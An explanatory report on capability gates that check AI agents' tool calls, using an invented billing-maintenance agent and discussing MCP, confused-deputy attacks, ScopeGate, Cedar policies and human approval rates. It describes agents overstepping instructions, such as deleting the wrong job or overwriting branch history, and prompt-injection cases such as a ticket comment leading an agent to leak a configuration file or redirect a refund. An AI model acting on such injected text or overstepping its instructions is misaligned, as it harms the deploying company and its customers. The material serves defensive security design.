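# Capability gates for AI agents: access control across many tools and code repositories

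## What a capability gate is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads a task, picks a tool (a function that does something like search a database or edit a file), reads the result and picks again. A capability gate is a component outside the model that checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it, or holds it until a person approves.

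Capability gates are a form of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data. Much of its vocabulary is about fifty years old, but the requests it handles have changed. An ordinary program makes the requests its programmer wrote into it, whereas an agent's next request depends on text the model has just read, some of it written by strangers. Agents can also use far more tools than before. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026.

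The rest of this report uses one invented example. A software company operates a maintenance agent with access to five components: a public documentation repository, a private repository containing the billing system's code, a ticket tracker, a chat tool, and a deployment tool that puts new versions of the software into service. A repository stores files, usually program code, and the history of their changes. Ines, an engineer on the billing team, asks the agent to deal with ticket 412, a customer's complaint that invoices round the sales tax incorrectly.

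### The path of one tool call

The model itself cannot open a file. A program called a harness turns the model's output into tool calls and returns the results. Suppose the company offers all five components through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to discover and call tools on separate servers. The MCP documentation describes a host application, such as a coding assistant, that connects to those servers as a client. The protocol is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its software kits.

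To read a file in the billing repository, the agent goes through five steps:

1. The harness sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server returns the name of every tool it offers, a description in plain language and a schema for the arguments, and the harness passes these to the model.
2. The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments, here a repository and a file path. So far the call is only text.
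3. The harness parses that text, checks the arguments against the schema and looks up the tool.
4. The harness sends the server a `tools/call` request with the name and the arguments.
5. The server runs its own code, often with a credential that it holds for the underlying service, and the effect takes place. The result travels back to the model, which reads it before proposing anything else.

A gate can sit anywhere between the model's output and its effect. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) lists three placements: inside the application that runs the agent, in a small proxy on the same machine, or in a central gateway. A gate can also sit in the tool server. The tool-call section of the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), requires servers to implement their own access controls.

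A gateway is a proxy through which the operator routes an agent's calls to its tool servers. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes gateways easier to run. Previously, a remote server could tie each client to a session, and the gateway had to inspect message contents (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Now each request is self-contained and includes its method and tool name in two HTTP headers, and servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree. Those two headers do not include the tool's arguments. A server's author can mark individual arguments to be copied into additional headers, but only if they are simple values such as text strings and whole numbers. A gateway that has to distinguish the billing repository from the documentation repository must therefore read the request body or rely on the server's author having marked the right argument.

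Mellafe Zuvic argues that the gate's placement makes no difference to security as long as every call with side effects passes through the gate and the policy stays out of the model's reach. The first condition is hard to meet. If the maintenance agent can run shell commands on a machine that stores a repository password, it can push code without sending a `tools/call` request, and the change bypasses a gate on the MCP route.

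### Why the check stands outside the model

Customers can comment on tickets. One comment on ticket 412 asks whoever works on the problem to first post the billing system's configuration file in the chat channel that outside partners read. An engineer would ignore the comment, but the model may follow it because it arrives as text, just as Ines's request did. This is called prompt injection, where instructions hidden in content that an agent reads change what it tries to do.

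Telling the model to disregard such instructions helps only some of the time. In a test of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic reports, the cheaper models meant for high-volume use attempted the forbidden call in about 60% of trials on average, and the flagship models in about 19%. The test ran in a sandbox and the averages are reported without confidence intervals, but even 19% is far too high for a component that guards a payment system. Mellafe Zuvic therefore treats the model as an untrusted parser. An attacker who controls a ticket comment can change the call the model proposes, but not the list of permitted channels that the gate checks the call against, provided that no part of the list came from model output.

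### Callers, actions, resources and grants

A gate needs a precise description of each request. The caller is the identity on whose behalf the request arrives, the action is the operation (read, write, post, deploy), and the resource is what the operation acts on. A grant is a recorded permission for a named caller to perform a named action on a named resource. In the example, a grant could allow the maintenance agent to read files in the billing repository when it acts for Ines.

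Of the three, the caller is the hardest to identify. Older writing calls it the "principal", which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. With agents, one request involves several principals. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoint. They also separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may do what it requests. A valid credential shows that a call comes from the maintenance agent, but not that the agent may deploy billing software for Ines.

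*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes all of a system's permissions as a matrix, with a row for each party that can act, a column for each resource it can act on, and the allowed operations in the cells. A system can store the matrix by columns, giving each resource an access control list of the parties that may use it. A repository with a list of members works this way. A system can also store the matrix by rows, giving each party a set of tickets called capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable proof that whoever presents it may use the resource it names.

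### The confused deputy

Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that systems based on access control lists and systems based on capability tickets are fundamentally different, though they seem to record the same facts. The classic illustration is an accident at a company that sold computer time, which Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

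The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, was stored in a system directory. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that file, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

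Every check worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own licence, but it could not indicate which one it was using for each file. Such a program is called a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority induces the program to use it.

Hardy describes several inadequate repairs. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The engineers added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but they soon met applications that needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators. Capabilities remove the ambiguity about which authority a program is using. The compiler holds one capability for its statistics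 file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

The maintenance agent is in the same position as the compiler because it has authority over billing code and reads text from people who don't. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy for this reason. Hardy's remedy only partly carries over. The compiler's programmer could fix in code which ticket went with which output, but a model makes that choice each time from the text in front of it. An agent with one ticket for the billing repository and another for the partners' channel can therefore still use both on a stranger's instructions. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate built on capabilities and acknowledges that narrow permissions are not enough when an attacker supplies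 the arguments of a legitimate operation, so the gate also checks where sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, came from.

### What a gate has to satisfy

Anderson calls a mechanism a "reference monitor" if it checks every access by a program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson requires any implementation to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

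All three requirements apply to the maintenance agent. The agent can write to repositories, so a policy file stored in one of them fails the first requirement unless someone else has to approve each change. The shell with the stored password fails the second. Anderson illustrated the third with GCOS III, an operating system of the time that suspended its memory checks while it worked on a user's behalf. One could call the whole operating system the monitor, but its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. A second language model that judges the first has the same problem, because nobody can analyse its behaviour completely either. Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, applies five fixed rules in order and uses no model.

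Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles complete the specification. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the permissions the job requires. To investigate ticket 412, the agent needs to read billing code, but it does not need to deploy anything until someone has reviewed the fix.

Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses any action nobody has expressly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this rule because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the agent fails at a legitimate task and somebody complains. If the system uses a list of prohibitions instead and the administrator forgets one, the forbidden action succeeds and goes unnoticed in normal use. A related rule, failing closed, applies when the check itself breaks. The system refuses the call if the gate crashes on a malformed argument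 or cannot reach its policy.

Complete mediation, the requirement that the system check every access to a protected resource, restates Anderson's second point and adds a warning about storing the results of checks to save time. If Ines moves to another team at noon, a gate that reuses the morning's result is wrong from then on. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a designer may accept a result that is ten seconds old, but should do so deliberately.

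### Deciding and enforcing

A gate has two parts, which may run on different machines. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision. The enforcement point intercepts the call and either blocks it or lets it through. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, a policy engine examines the proposed call and, if it approves, issues a short-lived signed permission. A separate gateway verifies the permission and only then forwards the call to the tool.

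The decision point and the enforcement point fail in different ways. A decision point with an excellent policy protects nothing if the harness records its refusals and runs the calls anyway. An enforcement point that no call can avoid is equally useless if the policy lists the wrong channel. A third fault occurs if the harness alters the arguments after the decision, so that the call that runs is not the one the decision point examined. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gateway compares the action and resource in the permission with those in the request immediately before it forwards the call.

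### Three meanings of "capability"

"Capability" has three senses in writing about agents. In AI research generally, a capability is something a model can do, such as write working code or find a flaw in a program. Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability gating" to mean choosing which tools an agent sees, so a capability in that sense is a tool. In the tradition of Hardy and of Saltzer and Schroeder, a capability is a permission in the form of an unforgeable ticket that its holder can pass to someone else.

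The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses "capability" to mean a protocol feature that a server declares it supports, such as "tools". The protocol's page on tools also warns that an identifier such as a shopping-basket number is "a name, not a capability", meaning that the server should check the caller each time and not treat possession of the number as proof of anything.

A model can have a capability in one sense and lack it in another. For example, it may be able to write a deployment command but be shown no deployment tool, while running on a machine whose stored credentials permit deployment. In the term "capability gate", "capability" means permission. The gate allows or blocks an action based on grants, which may be kept in a list or passed along as tickets. This report uses "tool exposure" to mean choosing which tools to show an agent, and "capability token" to mean a signed ticket.

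### Five requests, five checks

In the course of its work on ticket 412 the maintenance agent might make these requests:

| Request | Action and resource | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Open ticket 412 | Read, ticket tracker | Allow |
| Open the file that rounds the tax | Read, private billing repository | Allow |
| Propose a corrected paragraph about rounding | Write to a draft branch, public documentation repository | Allow |
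| Post the billing configuration file to the partners' channel | Post, chat tool | Refuse |
| Put the repaired billing system into service | Deploy to production, deployment tool | Hold for a release manager |

The refused request is well formed, and it uses a tool the agent needs, since Ines expects a progress note in her team's own channel. The request differs from that note only in its arguments, so a gate that checks only the tool's name must allow both messages or forbid both. For the deployment, MCP recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Its current revision also lets a server answer a call with a question, such as whether to delete three files, and proceed once the client resends the call with the answer. That answer has to come from a person with the right to give it, because if the harness let the model fill it in, the agent would be approving its own request.

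If the company leaves all five rulings to the components, the rulings can be inconsistent, even though each component's existing access settings might be sensible on their own. Suppose Ines leaves the billing team and an administrator removes her from its membership list. The billing repository checks the list and refuses the agent's next attempt to read code for her. The deployment tool receives only the agent's service account, with nothing to identify Ines, so it still lets her deploy the billing system through the agent. The ticket tracker copied the list that morning and will keep showing her internal billing tickets until the next copy.

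Components can also interpret rules differently. "Write" may mean commenting in the tracker, saving a draft in one repository, and changing the released version in another. One component may refuse a request that matches no rule while another allows it. Tool names can also cause errors. In Model Context Protocol, they should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, so the documentation server and the billing server may each offer a tool named `search`. A rule that allows `search` for public documents would then open the private repository too. The specification recommends adding a prefix to distinguish such tools, but advises against using the server's name for itself as the prefix, because two servers may choose the same name.

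To make consistent decisions across the five components, a gate needs a single identity for each caller and a single description of what each tool does. An MCP server can attach notes on how its tools behave, but clients must treat those notes as untrusted unless they trust the server, so someone at the company has to check the tool descriptions or write them.

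## Showing an agent a tool versus authorising a call

The harness decides which tools to show the model before the model proposes any calls, and that choice usually lasts the whole session. Per-call authorisation happens later, when a gate decides whether a proposed call, with its actual arguments, may run for this caller now. Mellafe Zuvic argues that, by default, popular software for building agents controls only which tools the model sees, which in effect lets the model authorise its own calls.

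### A refund to the wrong account

Suppose the company gives the maintenance agent a tool, `issue_refund`, to refund overcharged sales tax. The tool takes an amount and an account number. A stranger comments on ticket 412, claims to be the customer and asks for the money to go to a new account. The model follows the comment and proposes a refund of €18.40 to the stranger's account.

The schema for `issue_refund` requires a text string in the account field, so it accepts the stranger's account number, which came from text the stranger wrote. A schema can reject malformed arguments, but it doesn't specify who should receive the money. If the harness checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, the model's request is also the only evidence that the company permits the refund. The stranger can then choose who gets the money, because the company decided only that the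 agent may issue refunds.

A narrower tool would weaken the first premise, that a tool accepts any well-typed arguments. If `issue_refund` took only an invoice number and always paid the card the customer had used, the stranger would have no account field to fill. The stranger could still steer the model to another invoice, though, so a narrower tool reduces the number of values to check but usually still leaves some.

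The case for checking argument values doesn't require the second premise, that they may come from injected text, because values can be wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an approval system for the company's coding agent, reports that when a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A gate can check the value without establishing why the model chose it.

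How often a model proposes a forbidden call depends on the model and on the attacker's wording. In Mellafe Zuvic's 27-model test, the rate averaged 0.603 for the 12 cost-optimised models and 0.189 for the 15 flagships, but individual models varied widely. The cheaper gpt-4o-mini attempted the call in every trial, while the flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did. A trial counted as soon as the model issued the unauthorised call or reproduced a planted marker, so these rates measure attempts rather than breaches. In a separate comparison, mistral-large's rate rose from 0.027 to 0.459 when the attacker presented the same action as a necessary step in the user's task. That comparison used one author's attack texts and single-turn scenarios.

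More recent flagship models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July. With permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching models may therefore greatly change a company's exposure to attack, even if its permissions stay the same.

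### What three frameworks check by default

The third premise, that nothing else checks the values, is a claim about software. Mellafe Zuvic tested it in June 2026 by reading the public source code of three frameworks, which are libraries that developers use to build a harness. He fixed the versions so that others could repeat the audit:

| Framework | Version | What the default code checks |
|---|---|---|
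| LangChain and its companion LangGraph | commits `00ad96c` and `bdb323e` | The tool's name and, in common cases, the shape of the arguments |
| LlamaIndex | release 0.14.23, commit `520aa4e` | The tool's name |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit, for the payment company's services | commits `0b4961f` and `f54c9e6` | A list of permitted actions and the limits of the access key |

He looked for a deterministic check that runs after the model's output and before any side effect, examines the actual argument values, and refuses the call if they fail. None of the three had one by default. LangChain lets developers attach callbacks that observe a call, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably stop it. Stripe's toolkit has the tightest outer limits, but within them it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

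Mellafe Zuvic also demonstrated the failure using LangChain tools he built on a mock merchant system. He fed in a fixed model output requesting that the merchant's payout account be changed to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and LangChain made the change. With ScopeGate checking the call, the same request failed and the account stayed the same. Because he wrote the model output by hand, the demonstration shows how the framework handles a bad call but not how often models attempt one.

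Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, did the audit alone and also wrote the gate he proposes as the remedy. The audit covers the products' defaults, and developers can add their own check. He found that the products leave authorisation to the developer, who may not realise this, but he does not claim that any of them has a vulnerability.

He didn't examine Stripe's remote servers, which have further controls. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that pause or block an action based on conditions such as the amount, who is acting or the number of recent requests. For access keys tagged "agent", default rules require a person's approval for actions such as refunds, payouts and outgoing transfers. The rules run inside Stripe's service, so they should also catch calls that the toolkit forwards with such a key. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* says that from December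 2026 its MCP server will accept only agent-tagged keys or a sign-in by the user. Stripe doesn't say when the approval rules began, and they may predate the audit. None of Stripe's example conditions restricts the recipient, so the €18.40 refund would be held for a reviewer, who would have to notice the wrong account number.

In August 2026, LangChain still left the check to the developer. *LangChain Deep Agents*, a tutorial by the blogger rickhigh, demonstrates a hook that receives each proposed call and a function that runs the tool. The developer has to add this hook, and can then refuse a call by not running the function. The tutorial's example only logs calls. The audit's finding about LlamaIndex applies to release 0.14.23, and later releases may differ.

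Developers can also get the missing check from a supplier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a gateway that checks every tool request against written policies before the tool runs. The policies can test the tool's input values. The gateway blocks any call that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a call overrides any policy that permits it.

### ScopeGate's order of checks

ScopeGate takes the tool's name, its arguments and some trusted context, and returns "allow" or "deny". It goes through these steps:

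1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. A misspelled or newly discovered tool fails here.
2. Authorisation: for each argument that the policy constrains, the value must be on a list of permitted values. This is the check that the three frameworks lack.
3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a fixed maximum.
4. Idempotency: where the policy demands it, the context must contain an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. The key can't come from the model, which limits the damage if the model repeats a payment in a loop.
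5. Default deny: only a call that has passed every check may run, and an error at any step counts as a refusal.

An early version of ScopeGate's money rule rejected amounts above the ceiling. This let through "not a number", which software can store as a numeric value, because a test of whether it exceeds the ceiling returns false. The current rule accepts only amounts that are in range.

Suppose the company's policy allows refunds of up to €50 to the account on record for ticket 412. ScopeGate would then decide as follows:

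| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Delete the customer's record | Deny at scope, because the policy doesn't list the tool |
| Refund €18.40 to the stranger's account | Deny at authorisation |
| Refund €1,840 to the customer's account | Deny at the money ceiling |
| Refund €18.40 to the customer's account, with no trusted key | Deny at idempotency |
| Refund €18.40 to the customer's account, with a trusted key | Allow |

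A call has to pass all the checks, so their order affects only the reason for refusal that ScopeGate returns.

The design suits Mellafe Zuvic's example, a merchant with a single payout account, better than it suits refunds. ScopeGate checks each argument against a separate list and can't relate one argument to another. If the account list includes every customer, a dishonest customer can have someone else's refund sent to their own account. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that ties the account to the ticket and a trusted record to check it against. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so fifty small refunds with fifty valid keys would all pass, whereas a Stripe rule on the number of requests could hold them for review.

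The published procedure also uses the trusted context only to look for the idempotency key. It has no rule about who is making the call, although Mellafe Zuvic's definition of per-call authorisation includes the caller. To give Ines and a colleague different permissions, the company would have to load a separate policy for each.

### Why filter the tool list as well

Mellafe Zuvic calls tool exposure "necessary, but insufficient". Removing a deployment tool from the list shown to a model makes the model less likely to propose a deployment, so the gate has fewer bad calls to check and the agent wastes fewer steps on refused calls. A shorter list also takes up less of the model's context window.

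Filtering can only separate operations that belong to different tools. Stripe's MCP server offers a single tool, `stripe_api_write`, for every supported operation that creates, changes or deletes data, so the model doesn't have to read a long list of tools. An operator who shows the agent this tool exposes refunds, subscription cancellations and changes to tax settings together. These operations differ in their arguments, so allowing some and blocking others requires a check on each call. Stripe marks creating a refund as needing human confirmation.

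Discovery and invocation need separate checks because they are separate messages. A gateway could remove the deployment tool from the server's `tools/list` reply and still forward every `tools/call` request. The tool would then work for any agent that called it by name, and an attacker can put the name in a ticket comment. LlamaIndex avoids the simplest form of this mistake by looking up each tool in its own list before running it. But when the lookup fails, it returns a "not found" message to the model and raises no security event, so the operator may never learn of the attempt.

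*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway by Tuskira that filters the list of tools an agent sees and checks permissions again when the agent calls one. If an attacker persuades an agent to call a hidden tool, the gateway refuses the call. The gateway checks each call against a profile, which is a named set of permissions. By default, if the operator hasn't tied an access key to a profile, whoever holds the key can name any profile in the request. This default has the same flaw as the refund example, because the requester supplies its own permission.

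### Approval as a third outcome

Some calls are acceptable only if a particular person agrees at the time. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) models the gate's decision as allow, deny or ask. In this model, the system must never silently allow a call that the policy doesn't cover.

Designers disagree about which calls should need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that deny, then the rules that allow, and sending the remaining calls to a person. This limits the number of prompts, but the remaining calls include some that nobody has ever granted, and an attacker can get one through by triggering a prompt that a busy person approves. Suppose no rule mentions posting the billing configuration to the partners' channel. The gate prompts Ines, she clicks "approve" out of habit, and the file is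 posted, although she may have had no right to publish it.

In a company, approval should therefore be a condition attached to an existing grant. The maintenance agent has a grant to deploy the billing system provided that a release manager agrees, so the gate sends the release manager an approval request. The agent has no grant to post in the partners' channel, so the gate blocks the call without requesting approval. Ines can request a new grant, but issuing one changes policy, so someone with authority over the channel should do it outside the agent's session.

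Li and colleagues take a different view. Their system, ConLeash, turns a user's answer into a reusable rule. When an agent wants to search for prices, for example, the user can allow searches in one folder, and a later search elsewhere prompts the user again. This is reasonable in their setting because the agent works on the user's own files, so the user already has the authority that the answer passes on. Even so, ConLeash lets the user set prohibitions that no later approval can override, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients. Claude Code's version is weaker. Its automatic reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, but a user can leave automatic review mode or run the command by hand.

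An approval should cover one specific call. Under Stripe's rules, the service pauses the action, someone other than the requester decides, and an approved action completes automatically. A request expires after 14 days. The agent could lose its grant in that time, so a gate that works this way should check the grant again when the call runs. LangChain's approval feature lets a reviewer edit the arguments, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). An edited call is a new call, so it has to pass every check.

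Reviewers also need to see a call's arguments. A release manager who sees only "deploy tool" can't tell which version is about to go into service, and a reviewer who sees only `issue_refund` can't tell that the money is going to a stranger's account. The "conventional" interface in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study with 80 volunteer reviewers, is a prompt that shows neither the arguments nor the policy.

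### How often people approve

Anthropic put the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users accept at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% in August. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better measure is how many dangerous requests people catch.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support a product that replaces manual approval, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so engineers may do better on their own systems. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they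 were the same at the start.

Players did much better in the browser game analysed in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026). Over roughly 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three. However, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew they were there to find them. Even under those conditions, only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. An engineer at work sees far fewer threats and isn't looking for them, which probably explains much of the gap between the game and Anthropic's experiment.

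These results count against gates that learn permissions from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. A gate that treats each click as a preference would then grant lasting permissions based on approvals given by tired or rushed users. Users already grant lasting permissions by hand; according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

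Offering better choices in the permission prompt may help. In a study of 16 people by Li and colleagues, participants granted lasting permissions with a limited scope under ConLeash 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting, unlimited ones under ordinary prompts. The sample is small, and the result concerns which permissions people choose, not whether they notice an attack. Asking less often may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject many of those plans because of their quality. These findings favour using fixed rules for the maintenance agent's reads, drafts and posts, and asking for approval only for its rare deployments.

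The other way to reduce prompts is to have a model answer them. In the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Even a correct judgement of what the user wanted wouldn't establish that the user had the right to allow it. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes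 changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the billing deployment.

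## Writing one policy for many different tools

The maintenance agent's five components come from different suppliers, and their tools take different arguments. The chat tool takes a channel and a message, the deployment tool takes a service and a version number, and the repositories take file paths. The company can write one policy for all of them by translating every call into the same four fields before the gate decides: caller, action, resource and context. Context holds everything else the decision depends on, such as whom the agent is working for, what time it is and whether anyone has approved the call. If the company instead wrote separate rules for each tool in that tool's own terms, nobody could look in one place to see who may change the billing system.

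For ticket 412, the caller is always the maintenance agent, and the context always records that it is working for Ines. The other fields vary:

| Tool call | Action | Resource | Further context |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket(412)` | read | ticket 412 | none |
| `read_file(billing, tax/rounding.py)` | read | private billing repository | file path |
| `save_file(docs, draft-412, ...)` | draft | public documentation repository | branch |
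| `post_message(#partners, ...)` | post | partners' channel | message text |
| `deploy(billing, 7.3)` | deploy | billing system | version, approval |

The gate should translate each tool call into an action based on the call's effect, not the tool's name. If customers can read comments in the ticket tracker, then `add_comment` publishes text to outsiders just as `post_message` does, and both should become "post" so that one rule covers them. Other tools need more than one action. `save_file` stores a draft on one branch and changes the published documentation on another, so the gate has to check the branch before it can name the action. Someone has to work out these translations for every tool, and if one is wrong, the gate can apply the wrong rule to a call even when the policy is correct.

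### A policy and three requests

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing access policies. A short policy for the maintenance agent, in Cedar's style, could look like this:

```
// Rule 1: read billing code
permit (principal == Agent::"maintenance",
        action == Action::"read",
        resource == Repository::"billing")
when { context.user in Team::"billing" };

// Rule 2: post in the billing team's own channel
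permit (principal == Agent::"maintenance",
        action == Action::"post",
        resource == Channel::"billing-team")
when { context.user in Team::"billing" };

// Rule 3: deploy the billing system, with approval
permit (principal == Agent::"maintenance",
        action == Action::"deploy",
        resource == Service::"billing")
when { context.user in Team::"billing" &&
       context.release_manager_approved };

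// Rule 4: never post where outsiders read
forbid (principal, action == Action::"post", resource)
when { resource.external };
```

As with AWS's gateway, a request needs a matching `permit` rule, and any matching `forbid` rule overrides it. The order of the rules has no effect.

Suppose the agent first asks to read `tax/rounding.py`. The gate translates the call into the action "read" on the billing repository. Rule 4 concerns only posts, so it doesn't apply. Rule 1 matches the caller, the action and the resource, so the gate checks the rule's condition by looking up the billing team's members. Ines is among them, so the gate allows the call.

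Next, the agent follows the stranger's comment and tries to post the configuration file in the partners' channel. Rule 2 names a different channel, so no `permit` matches, which is enough to refuse the post. Rule 4 also blocks the post, because the company's records mark the partners' channel as external. It would still do so if somebody later added a rule that let the agent post in every channel.

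Finally, the agent asks to deploy version 7.3. Rule 3 matches the first three fields, but no release manager has approved the call, so the condition fails and Cedar returns "deny". The company wanted the gate to hold this call, but Cedar has no "hold" outcome. To identify calls it should hold, the gate can evaluate a denied request again with the approval set to true. If Cedar then returns "allow", only the approval is missing, and the gate sends the call to a release manager. For the partners' channel, Cedar still returns "deny", so the gate doesn't ask anyone for approval.

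Mistakes are easy to make even in rules this short. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample requirement that refunds be limited to "$500 or less", but the rule that follows tests whether the amount is below 500, so it wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. The error is harmless here because it only makes the rule too strict, but the same mistake in a `forbid` rule would allow a call that should be blocked.

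### Shell commands and web requests

A shell tool takes one argument, a text command that can do almost anything the machine can do. A literal translation into policy terms turns every call into the action "run" on the resource "this machine", so a rule can only allow all of them or none. The gate could try to parse the command, but its effect often isn't clear from the text. For example, `python fix.py` might correct a rounding error or upload the billing database, depending on what the file contains.

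*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a command that is safe the first time it runs and unsafe the second. An agent uploads a status report to an outside site, then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. A check of the command's text alone cannot distinguish the two uploads.

Tether runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It executes the command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back outgoing network requests. It also records the command's system calls, the low-level operations a program uses to open files and connections. It translates these into a small set of actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload this file to that host", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and sends the network requests.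 Otherwise it discards everything.

The translation is deliberately pessimistic. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as data moving between them, even if none did. On two benchmarks for coding agents, this wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs that Tether could trace. Tether can't follow in detail what happens inside a database or a background service, but it can block contact with them.

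A general web-request tool causes similar trouble. The agent could post to the partners' channel by sending a request directly to the chat service's web interface, and the gate would receive only an address and a block of data. To recognise such calls as posts, the gate would need to parse the request format of every service the agent can reach. Restricting the tool to approved hosts helps only partly, because the same host serves the team's channel and the partners' channel. Where possible, the company should give the agent `post_message` instead of the general tool.

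### Checking the object behind a name

Even when a tool is narrow, the gate can misjudge what it will affect. Suppose the chat service lets administrators merge channels and keeps the old names working as aliases. The billing team merged its `#billing-updates` channel into the partners' channel, so messages sent to the old name now go to the partners. If the company's list of internal channels still includes `#billing-updates`, a gate that compares names will allow the post.

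Comparing names more strictly wouldn't catch the alias, which is on the list and spelled correctly but now leads somewhere else. Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 hostile calls on ScopeGate, some with changed capitals, invisible characters or look-alike letters, and ScopeGate refused every one. The altered names failed because they weren't on the list. Aliases also get around prohibitions, since a rule against posting to `#partners` by name would miss a post to the alias `#billing-updates`.

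The gate therefore has to resolve the name, which means finding the object that the tool will actually act on:

1. It asks the chat service which channel `#billing-updates` currently refers to and gets back a permanent identifier.
2. It looks up that channel's properties, including whether outsiders can read it.
3. It replaces the name in the call with the identifier and evaluates the policy on the rewritten call.
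4. It forwards exactly that call. If the lookup fails or returns several channels, it refuses.

Without the replacement in step 3, the chat tool would resolve the name a second time, and an administrator could have changed where the alias points since the gate checked it. The gate can't prevent this for tools that accept only names. The chat server would have to check the permission itself when it resolves the name.

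The gate depends on the chat service here because no general-purpose gate has every company's aliases. *KAIJU* (2026), which describes a gate for agents, makes the same point about drones, whose permitted area only the operator knows. KAIJU's gate sends the proposed call to an outside service, which approves or rejects it. The service can use any amount of local knowledge, but this moves part of the policy into that service. When the gate requests only an identifier from the chat service, the decision stays in the company's own policy.

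### Tool manifests and changed tools

The translation and resolution steps both need facts about each tool. A tool manifest provides these facts by listing what each tool reads, changes and sends. The entry for `post_message` would record that the tool sends text to other people, that `channel` identifies the resource, and that the chat service's directory resolves it.

Since the company can't rely on a server's own notes about its tools, the manifest needs a separate, reviewed source. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps one catalogue for the agent, which may contain descriptions written by third parties, and another for the gate, which contains only reviewed entries. Each reviewed entry gives the tool an effect label, such as "read", "communication", "financial" or "delete", and marks the arguments that carry authority, such as a payment's recipient. A hostile description can still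 lead the agent to propose a bad call, but it can't change how the gate classifies that call.

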